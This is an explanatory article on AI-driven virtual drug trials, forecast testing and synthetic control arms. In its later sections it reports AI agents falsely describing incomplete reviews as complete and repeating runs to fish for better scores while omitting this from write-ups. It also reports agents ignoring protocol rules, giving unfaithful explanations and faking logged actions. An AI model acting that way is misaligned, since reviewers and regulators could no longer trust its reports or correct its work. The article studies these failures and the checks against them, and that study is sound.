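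RCT-DUPLICATE predicted the results of two trials in advance. For CAROLINA, a diabetes trial, the claims analysis gave a ratio of 0.91 and the trial later gave 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, which compared two prostate cancer drugs, the analysis gave 1.35 and the trial gave 1.28. The PRONOUNCE match is weaker evidence because the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, and almost any reasonable prediction would have fallen inside it. *Assessing the use of observational methods and real-world data* (Wallach, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes another project that emulated two trials while they were still running.

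### A simulated breast-imaging trial

VICTRE, a simulated trial that FDA scientists published in 2018, compared two types of breast X-ray: digital mammography, which produces a flat image, and tomosynthesis, which combines views from several angles into a stack of slices. A manufacturer had already compared the two in a trial with real patients and radiologists.

Badano, Graff and colleagues generated 2,986 digital breasts of varying size and density. They placed a small mass or a cluster of calcium specks in some of them, simulated the X-rays passing through, and used a program in place of radiologists to judge whether a lesion was present. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the reader rates a random image with a lesion as more suspicious than a random image without one. Tomosynthesis raised the AUC by 0.059 overall, by 0.090 for masses and by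 0.027 for calcium specks. Tomosynthesis had also performed better in the human study.

The team knew that result beforehand. The physics of X-rays needed little fitting, but the team had to choose the size and density of the lesions and design the program that read the images. These choices affect the size of the difference. If the lesions were very conspicuous, both methods might score 0.99, leaving no difference between them. The team also gave the program the location to check, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole breast. VICTRE is therefore better evidence about which method is superior than about how many more cancers a clinic would find.

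### A simulated trial of flow diverters

An aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery, and one in the brain can burst. A flow diverter is a fine mesh tube that doctors place across the opening of the bulge so that blood inside the bulge slows and clots. Sarrami-Foroushani, Lassila and colleagues simulated this treatment in a 2021 paper, using the shapes of 82 real aneurysms. They placed a virtual device in each and calculated the blood flow at normal and high blood pressure, which made 164 virtual patients.

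The team counted a simulated treatment as successful if the average speed of blood in the aneurysm fell by at least 35%, because the simulation did not model the months in which a clot forms. At normal blood pressure, 82.9% of simulated treatments succeeded. In three real trials, between about 75% and 87% of aneurysms closed completely.

The 35% threshold came from earlier patients with known outcomes, and a stricter threshold would have produced a lower success rate. The test was also easy to pass, because with 82 aneurysms the simulation's 95% interval runs from about 73% to 90%, and averaging the three trials would have predicted 79% without any simulation.

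The paper's more original predictions are about which patients' treatment will fail. Researchers can simulate treating the same aneurysm at two blood pressures, which no trial can do, and the simulations linked failure to high blood pressure and to arteries that branch off near the aneurysm. The match with the overall success rate doesn't test these predictions, because a model could get that rate right and still assign the failures to the wrong patients.

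### AI forecasts of drug trials

VICTRE and the flow-diverter simulation both reproduced results that their builders could look up. In a harder test, BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up, gave Reuters its forecasts for several large drug trials in July 2026, before the results were known. By October, it had been right on five of six, according to *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026). The company says it uses DNA sequencing to simulate bodies that meet a trial's entry criteria, then tests a model of the drug on them.

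Beasley also reported forecasts for trials due to finish by the end of the year, including two trials of litifilimab, Biogen's lupus drug. In December, Biogen announced that both had missed their main goals, as BioinvestGPT had predicted.

| Drug | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Right |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Right |
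| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Right, according to Reuters |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure | Right |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Right |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | Wrong |
| Litifilimab, for systemic lupus (two trials) | Failure | Right |

Someone tossing a coin for the first six drugs would get at least five right with probability

(6 + 1)/2⁶ = 7/64 = 11%.

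If 100 start-ups predicted trial results by tossing coins, about 11 would do this well, and those 11 would be the most likely to contact a journalist. The 95% confidence interval for BioinvestGPT's true accuracy runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. The litifilimab trials tested the same drug in the same disease, so they can be counted together as one more success, which raises the lower end to 42%.

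A coin flip is also a weak baseline. If Wainua's weak benefit counts as a failure, four of the first six drugs failed, and a forecaster who always predicted failure would have been right four times. A forecaster with 85% accuracy is about three times as likely to get six of seven predictions right as one with 60% accuracy. The company's record is therefore good enough to justify following its work, but not relying on it.

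Some of the forecasts were harder than others. BioinvestGPT went against informed opinion when it correctly predicted that del-desiran would fail. Novartis's chief executive had predicted annual sales of $5 billion for it, and the company's shares fell 11% when the drug failed. The melanoma vaccine's success was easier to predict because the vaccine had already reduced recurrences in a smaller randomised trial. Failure in lupus was also a fairly safe prediction. Diana Gallagher of Biogen told Reuters that only two biologic drugs had ever been approved for the disease, and that algorithms trained on history could be prone to predicting failure.

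A correct forecast doesn't prove that the model identified the right cause. BioinvestGPT described litifilimab as "suboptimal" for patients with systemic lupus. Biogen reported trends in the drug's favour and more improvement on placebo than in its earlier trial, and this placebo response may be why the trials missed their goal. In a separate trial, the drug clearly worked against cutaneous lupus, which affects the skin, and analysts still see a sizable market there (Bell, 2026, *Biogen’s closely watched lupus drug delivers mixed results in late-stage trials*). Beasley mentions no forecast for the cutaneous lupus trial, although a correct one would have shown that the model could tell the two diseases apart.

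After the pelacarsen trial failed, the company's co-founder, Bragi Lovetrue, said "we got the mechanism wrong," explaining that the model had left out inherited differences in the size of the particle the drug targets. This may be true, but almost any wrong forecast can be explained plausibly afterwards, so only new forecasts can show whether the correction helped.

### Other companies' claims

In 2024, the Israeli company QuantHealth announced that it had simulated more than 100 trials with 85% accuracy. It reported 88% accuracy for phase 2 and 83% for phase 3, and contrasted these figures with the shares of trials that normally succeed, about 29% and 58%. But accuracy and success rates measure different things. If 29% of phase 2 trials succeed, a forecaster who always predicts failure is right 71% of the time. QuantHealth's 88% is 17 percentage points above that baseline, a much smaller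 gap than the 59 points between 88% and 29%.

Insilico Medicine, an AI drug developer, reported in 2023 that its inClinico system was right on 79% of the phase 2 forecasts published in advance. Publishing them first was good practice, but 79% is not far above 71% either.

Other claims have even less evidence behind them. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) credits a model with forecasting a drug's success with "startling precision". One success, publicised after the result, is weak evidence of accuracy without a list of the model's other forecasts. Even so, Yicai Global reports that a hospital in Shandong plans to spend 2.6 million yuan (about $387,000) on a system for virtual trials and predicting efficacy.

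Drugmakers seem more cautious. Andy Plump, Takeda's research chief, told Reuters he did not think AI was close to making "definitive predictions". BioinvestGPT had forecast that Takeda's drug zasocitinib would fail in two bowel diseases. Results are due by the end of 2026.

Academic benchmarks let outsiders compare methods on the same trials. TrialBench (2025), for example, collects public data for predicting approval, dropout, side effects and other outcomes. Such benchmarks use finished trials, so they can't by themselves rule out that a model's training data included the results.

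### Leakage from training data

If a trial's result is in a model's training data, the model can appear to predict it. This problem, called leakage, is hard to avoid with large language models because their training data may include the press release, the journal article and years of commentary. Prompting the model to ignore this information does not remove it.

Leakage can also be indirect. Sponsors update registry entries after trials begin, so an entry downloaded today may show that the trial stopped early or enrolled half the planned number of patients. A drug's later history reveals its earlier results too, because companies rarely start a large programme of new trials for a drug that has failed.

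Splitting trials at random into training and test sets does not solve this. Suppose one of the two litifilimab trials in systemic lupus is in the training set and the other is in the test set. A model that has only memorized "litifilimab failed in systemic lupus" will predict the second result correctly without modeling the immune system at all. Developers can reduce the problem by training only on information from before a cutoff date and testing on trials that reported later. The safest test uses trials that have not finished, because no one has the results yet.

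### What a fair test requires

An outside party should hold dated copies of the forecasts before any results appear. The BioinvestGPT forecasts met this condition because they were sent to Reuters. The forecasts should also state what will count as success, because "weak benefit" could describe a trial that narrowly meets its goal or one that narrowly misses it.

The list of forecasts must be complete. Suppose a company predicts the results of 40 trials and gets 20 right. It could publish ten of those forecasts, nine of them correct, and every one would be genuine. Reuters could tell if BioinvestGPT dropped a forecast from the July batch, but the company has made predictions for a wide range of trials and chose which ones to share. A better test would cover every trial that meets a fixed rule, such as all phase 3 trials due to report in the next six months.

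The forecaster then has to beat simple alternatives on the same trials. One is the base rate for the phase and disease. For approval, about 12% of drug candidates succeed, according to Beasley, so always predicting failure would be right about 88% of the time. Another is the judgement of specialists or investors, who have read the earlier trials and may already have most of the information the model uses. Showing that a model with 80% accuracy is better than an alternative with a known accuracy of 60% takes about 40 forecasts. If the model's accuracy is 70%, it takes about 180.

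Forecasts should be probabilities, because a sponsor needs to know whether "success" means a 55% or a 95% chance. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the trial succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Three forecasters who each pick the right side five times out of six can have different Brier scores if they gave different probabilities.

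| Confidence in every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.157 |
| 90% | 0.143 |
| 99% | 0.163 |

All three have the same accuracy, but the one who claimed to be 99% sure scores worst because of a single confident mistake.

Testing a model gets harder once sponsors act on its forecasts. Francisco Beca, QuantHealth's chief medical officer, asked whether it is still ethical to put patients in a trial that will probably fail, and expects the answer to be no within a few years. Suppose that 40 of 100 drugs would succeed in trials, and that a model identifies both successes and failures correctly 80% of the time. If sponsors cancel every trial that the model predicts will fail, they avoid 48 failures but lose 8 drugs that work. Of the 44 trials they still run, 32 succeed. The success rate rises from 40% to 73%, which makes the model look excellent, but nobody finds out that the 8 lost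 drugs worked. To measure that error, sponsors would have to run some of the trials that the model predicts will fail.

### Predicting success is easier than estimating an effect

A trial usually counts as a success if its estimated effect is statistically significant, so a model can forecast success correctly while getting the size of the effect wrong. If a drug improves a score by 4 points and the trial can reliably detect 3, a model that predicts 12 points will correctly forecast success. But it would be badly wrong about whether the benefit justifies the drug's side effects or price.

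A trial's chance of success also depends on its size. Suppose a drug improves scores by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 10. A trial with 100 patients per group has a 29% chance of a significant result, and one with 400 per group has an 81% chance. Even when the true effect is known exactly, the best forecast is failure for the small trial and success for the large one, and those forecasts will be wrong 29% and 19% of the time. Part of a forecaster's accuracy therefore comes from the sample size in the protocol, and no forecaster can reach 100%.

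A test of effect sizes asks for a predicted effect with an interval and checks it against the trial's estimate. The interval has to allow for chance in the trial as well as error in the model. If the model's prediction of 3 points has a standard error of 1.5 and the trial's estimate has one of 2, the difference between them has a standard error of

√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5.

The trial's estimate should then fall within 4.9 points of the prediction 95% of the time, between −1.9 and 7.9. With a range this wide, one trial can hardly show that the forecast is wrong, so the test needs many trials. Investigators can then check whether about 95% of the results fall inside their prediction intervals, whether the predictions tend to be too high or too low, and whether the model does better than a simple rule, such as halving the effect from the previous trial.

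A synthetic control arm has to pass this harder test, because its average outcome goes directly into the estimate of the drug's effect. A model could forecast success and failure well across dozens of trials and still make errors larger than the nerve drug's 1-point benefit.

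## What errors can an AI modeller make, and do its explanations reveal them?

Suppose the sponsor of the nerve disease trial gives an AI agent the protocol, the data on 100 treated patients and a registry of 1,000 untreated ones, and asks it to estimate the drug's effect on the 12-month function score. If the agent does everything right, it finds that treated patients lost 10 points and comparable registry patients lost 11, a benefit of 1 point.

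At each step, the agent must turn a phrase in the protocol into a rule about columns and dates. A wrong rule usually runs without an error message, just as the right one would.

| Step | What the protocol means | What the code does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Patients who do not use a wheelchair at entry | Removes registry patients who used one at any time, including later | If a tenth of registry patients come to need a wheelchair and lose 25 points each, the rest lose 9.4. The drug seems to do harm. |
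| Units | Patients diagnosed in the past two years | Keeps patients whose time since diagnosis is 2 or less, although the registry records it in months | Only patients diagnosed in the past two months remain, at an earlier stage of disease than the trial's patients. |
| Time zero | Follow-up starts when a patient could begin the drug | Starts follow-up at diagnosis | A useless drug can appear to extend life. |
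| Dropout | Every eligible patient counts | Drops anyone without a 12-month score | If the healthiest fifth of registry patients lose 3 points and skip the visit, the rest lose 13. The benefit appears to be 3 points. |
| Variables measured after treatment | Adjust for measurements at entry | Also adjusts for the six-month score | If half the benefit has appeared by six months, the adjustment can remove that half and leave 0.5 points. |
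| Estimand | Patients count whether or not they kept taking the drug | Excludes patients who stopped | If the 20 who stopped lost 14 points and the 80 who continued lost 9, the benefit appears to be 2 points. |

Some of these mistakes are easy to make. The six-month score predicts the 12-month score better than anything measured at entry, so an agent that picks variables for their predictive accuracy will probably pick it. Much statistical software drops rows with missing values by default. The wheelchair rule uses information from after time zero and applies different criteria to the two groups. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a tutorial on emulated trials, lists both as typical eligibility errors.

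Verification catches these errors only if the specification states the correct rule. If the agent wrote both the code and the specification, they may contain the same mistake.

### A useless drug that adds three months

In another disease, untreated patients live 10 months on average after diagnosis. Their risk of death is constant, so anyone still alive can expect another 10 months, however long ago they were diagnosed. Patients must survive 3 months before they can start a new drug, perhaps because of a waiting list, and the drug has no effect.

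An agent measures everyone's survival from diagnosis. Treated patients have already lived 3 months at their first dose and live another 10 on average, so their average survival is

3 + 10 = 13 months.

The untreated average is 10 months, so the drug appears to extend survival by 30%.

The extra time comes entirely from who can enter each group. At this risk, e^(−3/10) = 74% of patients are still alive after 3 months. The other 26% die after 1.4 months on average. The untreated average includes them:

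0.74 × 13 + 0.26 × 1.4 ≈ 10.

Nobody who dies before 3 months can enter the treated group. Untreated patients who reach 3 months live 13 months on average, the same as the treated group, so comparing these two groups shows no effect.

With 100 treated and 1,000 untreated patients, all followed until death, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 months. The agent would report a statistically significant benefit, and its methods summary might read like this:

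> We compared survival between patients who received the drug and untreated patients from a national registry. In both groups, we measured survival from the date of diagnosis to death from any cause. We weighted the registry patients to match the treated group on age, sex and severity at diagnosis, and confirmed that all recorded characteristics were balanced. Treated patients survived 3.0 months longer (95% CI 0.9 to 5.1).

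Every sentence in this invented summary is true, but the summary leaves out the three-month wait. Using the same starting point for both groups even looks like a precaution against the time-zero error, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the wait has no particular reason to ask about it.

The agent could instead try to repair the error by counting treated patients' survival from the first dose and untreated patients' survival from diagnosis, but *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives this mismatch as its example of immortal-time bias. Here both averages are 10 months, which is the right answer, but only because the risk is constant. Suppose half the patients live 5 months on average and half live 15. Fewer of the frail patients reach the first dose, so the patients who reach it live another 11 months on average, and the useless drug seems to add a month. The tutorial's rule avoids both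 errors by requiring eligibility, treatment assignment and time zero to refer to the same moment of decision.

### Human analysts disagree too

Human experts also turn the same text into different code. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) asked nine teams to rebuild the patient group from a published study of a class of diabetes drugs in people who also had chronic lung disease. The researchers chose this study partly because it described its methods in unusual detail. Each team included a health data specialist and a clinician or epidemiologist. All the teams used the same software and the same lists of diagnosis and drug codes, so they had to work out only the logic.

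One of the original study's authors helped build a reference version with ten entry criteria, which selected 6,196 patients. On average, the nine teams matched it on four of the ten criteria. Their groups ranged from 2,159 to 63,619 patients, and their overlap with the reference group (patients in both groups as a share of patients in either) ranged from 0% to 35%.

Much of the trouble came from sentences that look clear. The published study required "at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters" with both diseases, based on diagnoses or medicines, in the year before treatment. The teams disagreed about whether both diseases had to appear at the same visit, whether a prescription alone counted, and whether that year included the day treatment started. Only 44,668 people in the database met the reference version's lung disease criterion, so the team that selected 63,619 probably applied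 it much more loosely.

The teams had only eight hours and worked on a single study. Ostropolets and colleagues compared only the patients selected, not the drug effects each group would have produced. They blamed the written description more than the teams' skill and argued that studies should always publish their code.

Access to the original code helps others reproduce a study's results. In *The reliability of replications*, 85 teams tried to reproduce the results of a study of immigration and policy preferences. Results matched the original in sign and statistical significance 95.7% of the time for teams that had the code, and 89.3% of the time for teams that had only a description. They matched to two decimal places 76.9% and 48.1% of the time, respectively.

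An AI agent therefore doesn't have to be perfect to match human analysts. But human teams usually know something about how a hospital or registry records its data, and an agent may have only the column names.

### How often do agents build the right patient group?

*VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), from the US hospital system Mayo Clinic, is the closest test to a control arm. The team wrote 24 study protocols and built artificial hospital databases to run them on. The hardest database had 1,024 tables, with several plausible sources for the same fact. An agent had to produce five linked outputs, including the list of patients with their treatment and starting date, the result of each entry criterion, and the number of patients remaining after each step. The team ran every protocol twice, clarifying one requirement after the first attempt, and checked the revised outputs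 against a known correct answer.

| System | Code ran | All five outputs could be checked | All five were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualTrialHarness | 46 of 48 | 46 | 44 |
| HealthFlow, adapted | 41 of 48 | 18 | 1 |
| EmulatRx, adapted | 23 of 48 | 3 | 0 |

HealthFlow's code ran in 41 cases. In 23, it returned an empty patient group, which anyone would notice. The other 18 produced results that looked complete, but 17 contained an error. In the cases the team examined, the causes included linking records to the wrong patient and failing to apply a corrected instruction about which data source to use.

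Li's team built the test and the best-performing system, and adapted the other two systems to the test, so its system's lead may not carry over to other tasks. Comparing versions of the team's own system is more informative. In the three more complex databases, an agent with only a description of the tables got none of 144 attempts right, and adding data dictionaries and other reference documents did not help. It got 87 right when it could search a library of local procedures, such as how to tell doses a nurse gave from doses a doctor only ordered, and 137 right when the system supplied the relevant procedure at each step. In the simplest database, the last two methods did about equally well.

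Most of the failures therefore came from a lack of local knowledge, which trial protocols rarely contain. A sponsor's agent could follow the nerve disease protocol word for word and still count patients as treated just because a doctor had once ordered a medicine for them.

Corrections also caused errors. Across all four databases, the clarification fixed 19 of the system's incorrect results but made 11 correct ones wrong. A reviewer who approves one version of a control arm can't assume that a revision changed only the part under discussion.

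The team also compared the agent's choices with analysts' code for 13 real requests at the Mayo Clinic. The agent selected 61% of the tables the analysts had used when it was given the local procedures, and 27% when it was not. Physicians had refined these requests while the analysts worked, so some mismatches may not be mistakes.

### Same data, different conclusions

Agents can reach different results even with the right patients. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models from 2025. Each agent received a hypothesis, a fixed estimand and one of three datasets, and chose everything else itself. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, the wrong estimand or a missing measure of uncertainty.

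The runs that passed still gave conflicting results. In a dataset on television news and political views, some estimated a positive effect and others a negative one. The differences came from defensible choices, such as how many variables to adjust for and whether to combine survey years.

The wording of the request also affected the agents' conclusions. The team told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. Among the runs that passed the audit, the encouraged agents supported the hypothesis more often, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Only describing the hypothesis as plausible had a much smaller effect. A sponsor's instruction to "find the most suitable control group to demonstrate the benefit" might fall between these prompts.

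Without such pressure, agents may vary about as much as people do. One of the datasets concerns whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, a question that 29 human teams had already studied. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' analyses amounted to a "yes". The human conclusions were spread fairly evenly from weak to strong, while the agents' clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no.

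AI agents that cluster on one method may simply share a habit, so their agreement can make a result look more certain than it is. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave the same stock market data to 100 agents based on Claude Sonnet and 50 based on Claude Opus, two of Anthropic's models. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one family of statistics and all of the Opus agents chose another. Within the family that most Sonnet agents chose, the purely computational choice of whether to keep a number's sign or use its absolute value moved the median estimate from −0.6% to +1.6% a year.

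Small technical details can change the result. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), models gave different answers to one data analysis task even with identical prompts and settings. One cause was how the code sorted records with the same date, which affected the choice of a person's first record. In a control arm, that record might set time zero. The models wrote their code in a single attempt, so agents that check and revise their work may do better or worse.

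### Models of drug levels

A 2025 review, *Pharmacometrics in the Age of Large Language Models*, found only a handful of studies that had tried language models on pharmacometrics, the modelling of drug levels and their effects. In one of the favourable studies, *Assessing the Potential of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models to Assist Experts*, ChatGPT and Copilot helped to build a model of an antibody given as a single dose. The study describes the resulting estimates as highly accurate.

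*PKGPT*, published in April 2026, tested a more independent agent on three public datasets and compared the agent's models with a human expert's. All of the agent's models ran and converged, meaning the software settled on a set of estimates. For theophylline, an asthma drug, the estimates were close to the expert's. For the blood thinner warfarin, the agent chose the same basic structure as the expert but fitted the data worse, scoring 484 to the expert's 294 (lower is better). For the antibiotic tobramycin, it correctly divided the body into two compartments but estimated the volume of the second at 149 litres, compared with the expert's 13.

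An expert would question the figure of 149 litres, because tobramycin stays mostly in the fluid outside cells, and an adult has far less than 149 litres of that fluid. The software had no check for this and reported success. The agent also missed patient characteristics known to affect these drugs, and its results varied between runs.

### Reports that do not match the work

An agent could make any of these errors and still accurately report what it did, but sometimes the report itself is wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on 12 recent models on five review tasks, such as checking a company's code for security faults. They compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it.

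In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Its reports on these incomplete reviews were misleading 80% of the time. About half of them falsely described the review as complete, and most of the others didn't mention the gap. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% to 96% across models. When they left files unread, more capable models were no less likely to write misleading reports than weaker models in the same family.

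Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the team had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but their readers knew that something might be missing. The team designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates may not apply to shorter work. But building a control arm from a large registry with hundreds of pages of documentation is similarly demanding.

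*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a related problem in scientific work. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better method for training AI. Neither came close to a recent human invention. Both repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

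A sponsor's agent could do the same with digital twins. Suppose the drug's true benefit is 1 point. The agent trains the twin model ten times with different random starting values, and the predicted average decline varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the agent keeps the version that predicts the steepest decline, it adds about 0.8 points to the drug's apparent benefit, on average. It could then describe the chosen model accurately in its report and leave out the other nine.

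Written instructions don't reliably prevent such behaviour. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another test of AI research, in which agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to have their work reviewed. So a protocol that allows only one control group may not stop an agent from trying several.

### Do explanations give the real reasons?

Two very different analyses could produce the same summary of the useless drug, so a reader cannot tell from the summary which one the agent ran. In the first, the agent mistakenly treats diagnosis as a fair starting point and uses it once. Its explanation is sincere but repeats the mistake. In the second, the agent tries five starting points, keeps the one with the largest benefit, and then gives a clinical reason for choosing diagnosis, even though it chose diagnosis because of the result.

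Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. An analysis can be right or wrong whether or not its explanation is faithful, so faithfulness alone is little evidence of whether a control arm is valid.

A common test of faithfulness uses hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should usually mention the professor.

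A 2025 Anthropic study of this kind tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently left out what had driven their answers, with disclosure rates as low as 25%. Newer models have since replaced both.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* tested reasoning models that anyone can download, and examined their working and final answers separately. A keyword search found that the working acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of cases and the final answer in only 28.6%. In this test, people who read only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements. The 87.5% does not show that models have become more honest since 2025, because the models and the counting method were different.

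*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to counting mentions of a hint, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it, which the model then gives. Its experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Lie to Me* (2026) also cites an earlier finding that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, although that test used only one type of hint.

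In a control arm, the hint might be a line in the sponsor's request, such as "we expect the drug to slow decline by about 30%". If the agent then picks a registry extract that gives 28%, it may cite only data quality in its explanation. That reason is sound if the extract really is the best one, whether or not the agent mentions the 30%, but the explanation alone isn't enough to establish that it is.

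A famous dataset can also act as a hint. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled the published findings on red cards instead of analysing the data. An agent assembling controls for a well-known disease could likewise report the rate of decline it remembers from the literature.

### Why written reasoning still helps

Written reasoning can still help a reviewer. Owen and Bye could tell that the models had identified the problem with their repeated runs because the transcripts included the models' reasoning. The write-ups alone would not have shown this. The AI auditor in the study of 4,946 analyses also read each agent's messages, code and intermediate results, which let it check whether the numbers in the report came from a calculation.

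An agent's reasoning can also expose an honest mistake that the agent never recognises. Suppose its working includes the sentence "Treated patients started the drug at least three months after diagnosis, but I will use diagnosis as the start because both datasets record it." An epidemiologist reading that sentence would see the problem at once, but the agent's final summary left this detail out.

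An admission is much stronger evidence than silence, however. Suppose that 20% of analyses use an improper shortcut, and that the reasoning admits it in 25% of those cases and never raises a false alarm. Among analyses whose reasoning looks clean, the share with a shortcut is

(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) = 16%.

Reading the reasoning has caught a quarter of the shortcuts, but an analysis that looks clean is still almost as likely to contain one as it was before the reasoning was read. If the reasoning revealed 87.5% of shortcuts, only 3% of the clean-looking analyses would contain one. Nobody has measured how often reasoning reveals shortcuts in control-arm analyses, and the rate could differ between models and kinds of shortcut.

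An agent's reasoning is also different from a record of its actions. Confirming an agent's claim that it opened a file requires a log that the agent can't alter. Agents can sometimes alter their logs. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test. Some of the agents expected the scoring system to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked actions.

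## Which checks find errors without relying on explanations?

A reviewer can test an agent's analysis without asking the agent to explain it. The analysis in which a useless drug seemed to add three months of life is a hard case for such tests. Its code ran without errors, its summary contained no false sentence, and it would pass several standard checks. But the agent had counted everyone's survival from diagnosis, although patients had to survive three months before they could start the drug.

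### A protocol that a computer can read

Checking can begin before the analysis. The sponsor writes each rule of the protocol in a fixed format that specifies the data column, unit and date the rule uses. Someone outside the team stores a dated copy before anyone sees the outcomes. A program can later compare the agent's work with each rule. For example, an independent log can show a reviewer that the agent tried five control groups when the protocol allowed only one.

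A fixed format can also expose a gap in the protocol. The useless drug's protocol specifies only "survival after diagnosis," and the flaw becomes clear when the format requires three separate dates.

| Date | Treated patients | Registry patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patient meets the entry criteria | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Patient joins the group | First dose, at least 3 months later | Diagnosis |
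| Follow-up starts | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |

A program can reject any protocol that lists more than one date for the same group. If the format had only one field for the start of follow-up, the sponsor would enter "diagnosis" and the agent's code would match the protocol exactly.

The trial-building system from the Mayo Clinic works partly in this way. Li and colleagues gave it "contracts", structured records of decisions such as the data source, the treatment groups and time zero. The system sets time zero before it applies the entry criteria, because a rule like "no chemotherapy in the past year" depends on when the year ends. The main experiment cannot show how much the contracts helped, because every version tested used them.

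When a trial uses digital twins, the protocol has to cover the model too. *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) recommends specifying in advance the training data, the type of model and how its settings will be chosen, then locking the finished model before trial outcomes are available. Some methods have to update the model with those outcomes, so the sponsor fixes the updating procedure instead. Either rule would stop an agent from training ten twin models and keeping the one that makes the drug look best.

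### Automatic checks of units, dates and counts

Once the agent has built the two groups, a program can test them against simple rules. Dates must fall in a possible order, with diagnosis before the first dose and the first dose before death. Values must be plausible for their units. If the average time since diagnosis is 13 months in the trial and 1 month in the registry, the code has probably confused months with years. Patient counts must add up from one step to the next, and a step that removes nearly everyone is worth checking.

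Counting early deaths would expose the useless drug. None of the 100 treated patients died in the first 3 months after diagnosis, compared with about 259 of the 1,000 untreated ones. If both groups had faced the same risk, the chance of no early deaths among 100 patients would be 0.74¹⁰⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But the program needs a rule that requires this count. Checking the order of dates would find nothing wrong, because each date is possible.

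Other rules apply to the finished tables. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a tool that recalculates each percentage from its count, compares patient numbers across related tables, and checks that no specific side effect has more cases than its category. The three statisticians, from the drug companies Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb, point out that such errors still reach regulators, citing published corrections to briefing documents for FDA's cancer drug advisers.

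One tool uses ordinary code for every numerical decision and a language model only to recognise what each row of a table means. When its developers planted errors in tables with the expected labels, the code alone found all of them. When they reworded the labels, it found 53%, because it no longer recognised some rows. Adding the language model raised this to 99%. The tool only checks whether reported numbers agree with one another, so it would not flag results for a useless drug if those numbers were consistent.

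### Independent reprogramming

Drug companies often have a second programmer write the analysis again from the protocol without seeing the first program, and a reviewer then compares the two sets of results. The reviewer should compare every patient's group, starting date and outcome, not just the totals, because, as Li and colleagues point out, two control groups of 1,000 can contain different patients or start their follow-up on different days.

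Reprogramming is good at finding slips. If one programmer drops everyone with a missing score and the other keeps them, the patient lists differ and someone has to find out why. Reprogramming also exposes an ambiguous protocol when programmers interpret it differently, as nine human teams did when they recreated the same group of diabetes patients.

This check fails when both programmers misinterpret the protocol in the same way. Suppose the protocol for the useless drug specifies "survival after diagnosis in patients who did and did not receive the drug". Both programmers count survival from diagnosis and find averages of 13 months with the drug and 10 months without it. Their results match exactly, so the reviewer may become more confident in a false result.

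### Why two AI systems may share an error

The second programmer may also be an AI system. The two models were probably trained on many of the same papers and code examples, including the bad practices in them. They also work from the same protocol and the same columns. If both datasets record the date of diagnosis, both models may choose it as the starting point.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both miss an error. If they miss it with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the chance is

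p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, 1% of errors get past both. That share rises to 3.3% if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.26, and to 4.2% if it is 0.36.

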